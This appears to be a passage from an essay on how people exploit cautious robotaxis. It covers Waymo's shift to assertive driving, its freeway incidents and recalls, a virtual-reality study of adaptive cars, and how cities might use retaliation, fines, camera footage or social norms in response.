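A hidden rule stays hidden longest when outsiders get few chances to test it and the results are hard to interpret. Larsen needed to act against Timber Hill's program only a few times to understand it, because it responded immediately and in the same way each time. Taxpayers get one try a year, and those who are audited may not know whether the tax office's secret formula or chance selected them. Random audits therefore make the formula harder to work out, and they also catch some people whom it misses.

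Hiding a rule also makes more sense when honest people don't need to know it and someone independent can inspect it. A fund's trading schedule meets the first condition fairly well, although announcing a trade can attract buyers in a busy market. A robotaxi's driving rules meet few of the conditions, because thousands of people see how the car responds every day, and the people who share the road with it need to know what it will do.

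## Assertive driving, retaliation and law

A robotaxi company can't easily hide how its cars drive, and it can't have them hit people at random. But it can make the cars yield less readily, and other people can penalize anyone who abuses the cars. Neither defense hides how the cars drive, and penalties work only if people know about them.

### Robots that freeze

A car that waits too readily has trouble getting anywhere even when nobody is exploiting it. Robotics researchers call an extreme version of this the freezing robot problem. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) explains that once a robot's surroundings are complex enough, its planning software classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary maneuvers.

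People get through the same crowds because they make room for each other, which simple planning software doesn't take into account. Suppose that ten people are walking toward a robot, and that each would have a 10 percent chance of ending up in its path if they ignored it. The chance that the path stays clear is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent

so the robot waits. But if 95 percent of the people who would have been in the way step aside, each person has only a 0.5 percent chance of blocking the path, and it stays clear with a probability of

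0.995¹⁰ ≈ 95 percent

*Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) proposes software that expects people to cooperate in avoiding a collision. This approach works only if they do. Pedestrians who know that a robotaxi will stop have no need to step aside, and software that learned from enough encounters with them would expect less cooperation and freeze more often.

Two cautious drivers can also block each other. One participant in the study *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) usually tried to yield to Waymos at San Francisco's hilly intersections. The Waymo would wait too, and they "stopped and stared at each other for up to 30 seconds" before the driver went first. So a person who goes ahead of a hesitant Waymo isn't always exploiting it, and may be helping both cars get moving.

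### Waymo's change of style

Waymo has responded to complaints about timid driving by making its cars more assertive. Bindley (2025) reports in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the cars used to wait if they reached a stop sign at the same time as someone else. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company has been trying to make them "confidently assertive." He said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

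Ludwick gave the example of a delivery truck stopped in the lane. Drivers aren't supposed to cross a double yellow line, but they aren't supposed to obstruct traffic either. Waymos now cross the line to get around the truck, as a person would. In a ranked list of rules like nuTonomy's, this would mean ranking "do not block traffic" above "do not cross the double line."

The change has helped passengers. Jennifer Jeffries, who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, used to avoid them for trips downtown, and once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She now thinks they maneuver at least as well as an Uber driver.

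Ludwick's reasons were about traffic, not bullying, but moving off promptly should reduce bullying too. Suppose that at a busy intersection another driver becomes ready to go about once every six seconds on average, at random moments. If the car hesitates for three seconds when its turn comes, the chance that someone else is ready before it moves is

1 − e^(−3/6) ≈ 39 percent

If the car hesitates for one second, the chance is about 15 percent. It can lose fewer turns without threatening a collision, because it can still brake for anyone who pulls out. Nobody seems to have measured whether people cut off Waymos less often since the change.

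### Complaints and violations

Waymos' assertive driving sometimes takes away other people's turns. Bindley describes a Waymo that set off from a multi-lane four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting, which is close to what Riley Rojas does to Waymos. Another Waymo startled a pedestrian by accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, pulled over a Waymo after watching it make an illegal U-turn. A Waymo operator apologized through the car's speaker, but the officers couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver.

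The new style may not explain all of this. A year before Bindley's article, *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reported that a Washington Post columnist had recorded more than a dozen Waymos not stopping for him at a marked crosswalk in one week. So a pedestrian who assumed that a Waymo always yields, as in the crosswalk model, would sometimes have been wrong.

The problems of 2026 have been more serious. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* reports that Waymos in Austin and Atlanta illegally passed stopped school buses, and kept doing so after a software update. In November, a camera recorded a Waymo trying to get around highway patrol cars on a San Francisco freeway (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*). A week later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways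 after incidents in construction zones, citing an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways everywhere in the United States (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Waymo later issued two recalls on the same day, together covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for failing to stay stopped when police officers signaled by hand.

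Most of these incidents look like failures to understand a situation, not impatience. But assertive driving makes that understanding more important, because a car that goes around a stopped delivery truck has to recognize that it mustn't go around a stopped school bus or a police car. A car that waited behind all of them would be annoying but wouldn't make this mistake. It isn't publicly known whether Waymo's change of style contributed to the incidents.

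More assertive driving also has not stopped Waymo's cars from freezing. On July 4, 2026, they blocked streets in San Francisco as people gathered for the fireworks. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that the cars had struggled with the growing numbers of vehicles and pedestrians and ended up "immobilized in travel lanes" (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). Waymo replied that its cars had coped with other big events, including the Super Bowl.

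*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by US car insurers, found that Waymos had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. This is good evidence that the cars are safer than people overall, but it can't show whether assertive driving has made them safer or more dangerous.

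Phil Koopman, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that companies want "a social license to break rules" in return for a promise that they may someday save lives. His objection seems weak for crossing a double line to pass a truck, since people do it every day, but it is much stronger for passing a stopped school bus, because that rule protects children who may run into the road.

### Adapting to the other driver

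A car could respond to how each driver behaves instead of being more assertive with everyone. Yang's team, mostly at Cornell University, tested this in virtual reality with 50 drivers from New York City, whose average age was 27. Each drove through 12 intersections with yield signs but no traffic lights, and an automated car always timed its approach to arrive at about the same moment. One group had the right of way in most of the layouts, and the automated car had it for the other group.

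The automated car drove in one of three ways. The adaptive car used a neural network trained on recordings of pairs of human drivers meeting at intersections. It slowed down and repeatedly updated its decision about whether to cross, depending on what the participant did. The always-yielding car crept forward at a constant speed until it reached the intersection, then drove on. The never-yielding car went straight through.

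After each encounter, participants rated on five-point scales how hesitant, relaxed and stressed they had felt. The table shows the average difference from their ratings for the always-yielding car.

| | Adaptive car | Never-yielding car |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitance | −0.39 | −0.41 |
| Relaxation | +0.55 | −0.35 |
| Stress | −0.49 | +0.29 |

All of these differences are too large to be plausibly due to chance. Participants felt best about the adaptive car and rated its behavior the most familiar. They were least sure what to do in front of the always-yielding car. "I didn't know if I was supposed to go or not," said one, who waited until the car went.

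That result may have more to do with the car creeping forward than with it yielding. A car that rolls slowly toward an intersection looks as if it might go at any moment, and one participant called it "pushy aggressive" because impatient people inch forward the same way. A car that stopped fully and stayed there might have caused much less hesitation.

The study measured participants' feelings. Yang and colleagues also recorded how participants drove but left that analysis for a later publication, so the results don't show whether people took the adaptive car's turn less often. All three versions looked the same and appeared in random order, so participants had little chance to learn which one would give way.

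An adaptive car may not be hard to bully, because it imitates people, and people often give way to pushy drivers. When the never-yielding car took one participant's turn, the participant said that in real life they would "just get out of their way." Software that learned from drivers like this would also give way. It would be harder to bully only if it learned from people who stand their ground, or if its designers adjusted what it had learned.

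The interviews also showed how people decide who should go first. Forty-six of the 50 interviewees mentioned who arrived first, and many thought that a car turning left should wait. Only four mentioned the legal rule that when two cars arrive together at right angles, the one on the left yields. A car that always took its legal right of way would therefore often seem rude to New Yorkers, and some people who go ahead of it sincerely think it is their turn.

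Yang and colleagues want companies to rely more on software that learns from data and less on fixed rules. They acknowledge that such software is hard to interpret, which would weaken Mobileye's case for predictable machines. A company could preserve some predictability by letting the learned software decide when to go while a fixed rule decides when the car must brake.

### Retaliation outside the laboratory

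On the virtual one-lane bridge, many participants stopped bullying a car that retaliated by blocking them at the next crossing. A real robotaxi seldom meets the same person again, as that car always did, so it would have to retaliate on the spot, or the fleet would have to share a list of people to punish.

Retaliating on the spot mostly hurts other people. The car in the experiment blocked the bridge for 18 seconds. On a real road, that would delay four cars waiting behind it by a total of 72 seconds, and an ambulance further back by 18 seconds. It would also delay the passenger, who did nothing to deserve it.

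A shared list would be more precise, but license plates identify cars, not drivers, and pedestrians don't have them. The car would also have to judge people's intentions. Suppose that 1,000 drivers go out of turn ahead of a fleet's cars in a day, and 100 of them are deliberately exploiting the fleet. If the software recognizes 80 percent of the exploiters but also flags 20 percent of the 900 who made an honest mistake, it punishes 80 guilty drivers and 180 innocent ones. It would need to be much more accurate for most of the people it punished to deserve it.

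Blocking a road on purpose would also be hard to defend legally. Ludwick gave obstructing traffic as an example of what a car shouldn't do. Since July 2026, California police have been able to cite a driverless car's manufacturer for traffic violations (Asperin, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*, 2026). Another California law allows fines of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi blocks emergency responders for more than 30 minutes (IBTimes UK, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*, 2026). An 18-second delay would be far below that limit, but a company whose cars did this deliberately could still face restrictions, which a state can impose quickly on a company it doesn't trust, as the DMV's freeway order shows.

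A milder form of reciprocity seems safe and legal. Robotaxis do people favors that the law doesn't require, such as slowing down to let them merge from a side street. A car could stop doing this for a driver who has just forced their way in front of it, while still braking if a collision threatened. A driver it misjudged would lose only a few seconds. Such a small penalty would also be a weak deterrent, because drivers who force their way in don't depend on favors.

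### Footage and fines

The state can punish bullying without making the car do anything dangerous. It doesn't need a new law for drivers like Rojas, because going out of turn at a stop sign is already an offense, whoever is waiting. US law likewise forbids spoofing whether a person or a program responds to the order. Catching people has been difficult, but a robotaxi's cameras make it easier.

A fine could deter people even if the police seldom issued one. If cutting in saves a driver 10 cents' worth of time, a $100 fine makes it unprofitable once the chance of being fined exceeds one in 1,000. People have to know about the fine, but a city can advertise it.

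The authorities have mostly acted against people who damage the cars. Barmann reports that San Francisco prosecutors charged a man with felony vandalism in 2025 after four incidents. The Denver district attorney, however, hasn't charged the man who traps Waymos with cones.

The company also controls the evidence. One night in May 2026, two people attacked a Waymo in San Francisco while Sherman Watson sat in the front passenger seat. For about ten minutes he couldn't honk or get customer service to move the car, and the attackers shattered the windshield. Watson feared for his life, but Waymo refused to give him the video. The police couldn't seek a warrant for it unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges. A company that worries about its image may prefer not to press charges.

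Giving police the footage automatically would solve this problem, but it would also give them recordings of everyone Waymo's cars pass, almost all of whom have done nothing wrong. If police could search the recordings for drivers who cut in, they could also search them for someone who attended a protest. A narrower rule would give police a short clip of a specific offense, and would give people in Watson's position a right to footage of what happened to them.

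Virginia decriminalized jaywalking in 2020, Denver and California in 2023, and New York City in 2024, according to Changing Lanes' newsletter essay *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*. These changes were mainly meant to take away a power that police had abused. As a result, the fine that Michieli and Badia added to their model to keep people from crossing without priority is no longer readily available in several places where robotaxis drive.

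The new penalties fall on the companies, and small fines don't always deter them. San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and July 17, 2026, according to Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*. The fines totaled $957,008, or about $115 each. The city issued about 11 tickets a day in 2025 (4,178 in total) and about 21 a day in 2026 (4,131 by July 17). The fleet probably grew too, but the fines haven't persuaded the company to stop parking illegally.

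### Four options for a city

The newsletter Changing Lanes lists four ways a city could respond to people who exploit robotaxis. The city could tolerate them, use the cars' cameras to identify and fine them, or give robotaxis their own lanes, with curbs or fences to keep others out. The newsletter recommends the fourth response, a cultural one in which people come to regard abusing a robotaxi as shameful, like cutting in line.

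The newsletter predicts, without offering data, that acceptance would end in gridlock. Cyclists would stop checking before they merge, delivery drivers would double-park in front of robotaxis, and buses and ambulances would get stuck in the resulting traffic. Its author concedes that acceptance would also make cities more liveable, and Millard-Ball welcomes self-driving cars partly for that reason. Elderly people would no longer have to hurry across before the light changes, and children could safely cross the street to a friend's house.

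Whether stepping out in front of a robotaxi saves time overall depends on the street. Suppose a pedestrian saves 30 seconds by crossing at once and delays each vehicle by eight. On a quiet street with one car carrying one passenger, the net saving is 22 seconds. On a busy road with ten such cars and a bus carrying 30 people, the pedestrian still saves 30 seconds but the passengers lose 320. So it makes sense to accept this behavior on residential streets, but much less so on main roads and bus routes. While people still drive most cars, accepting it is also dangerous, because someone who gets used to stepping out in front of robotaxis may do it in front of a driver who isn't looking.

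Separating pedestrians from automated vehicles would suit busy roads. Changing Lanes describes a city where main roads are reserved for automated vehicles and pedestrians cross only at set points, with slow streets in between that everyone shares. The newsletter argues that this would take too long in existing cities. One of its readers also worries that fences and footbridges would leave pedestrians worse off than they are now. Separation wouldn't solve robotaxis' other problems. California has banned Waymo from freeways, even though pedestrians are already kept off them.

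According to the newsletter, that authority will never exist in the West, for reasons of privacy and politics. That claim seems too strong for drivers, because many Western cities already mail fines to the owners of cars that speed cameras catch. It is probably right for pedestrians, because identifying them would require facial recognition, and it would be strange for a city to stop policing jaywalking and then start scanning faces to protect robotaxis from jaywalkers.

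### Relying on culture

The case for relying on culture is that norms are inexpensive, adapt quickly and have worked before. The newsletter Changing Lanes compares bullying robotaxis to smoking in restaurants, which was once common and is now a source of "social horror." It says people should understand that cutting off a robotaxi delays a nurse on the way to work rather than a technology company. It also suggests that the car could sound a loud alarm, or an employee could tell the offender over a loudspeaker to step away.

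People bothered by a smoker are in the same room and can complain, but a robotaxi's passenger sits behind a window, and often there is no passenger. The Spanish laboratory experiment also gives some reason to doubt the newsletter's assumption that people would behave better if they thought of the passenger. People who played repeatedly took advantage of an artificial agent even though it was acting for another person.

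The results from Japan are more encouraging, because people there felt more guilt about exploiting an AI than Americans did. Norms toward machines can apparently differ between countries, but no one designed Japan's, and it isn't clear how a city could copy them. The reader who replied to the newsletter agreed that the answer lies in culture and asked how anyone could create or manage it.

The newsletter cites a television report about people harassing a Waymo passenger in San Francisco as a sign that the norm is already forming. Such reports may shame some viewers, but others learn from them that the cars stop. Rojas posted a video of her own habit, so she evidently didn't expect it to embarrass her.

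An alarm, like other punishments the car might deliver, would affect people who did nothing wrong. Everyone on the street would hear it, including residents, and it would sometimes go off by mistake. It would be easier to justify against someone climbing on the car than against someone who pulled out first at a stop sign.

People are also more likely to be considerate toward companies that are considerate. Christopher White, who runs the San Francisco Bicycle Coalition, told Streetsblog NYC that Waymos regularly stop in bike lanes to let passengers in and out. According to White, the company has said that expecting its cars to stay out of bike lanes is "too high a bar." Cyclists who have to swerve into traffic to get around a stopped Waymo have little reason to feel guilty about making another one wait.
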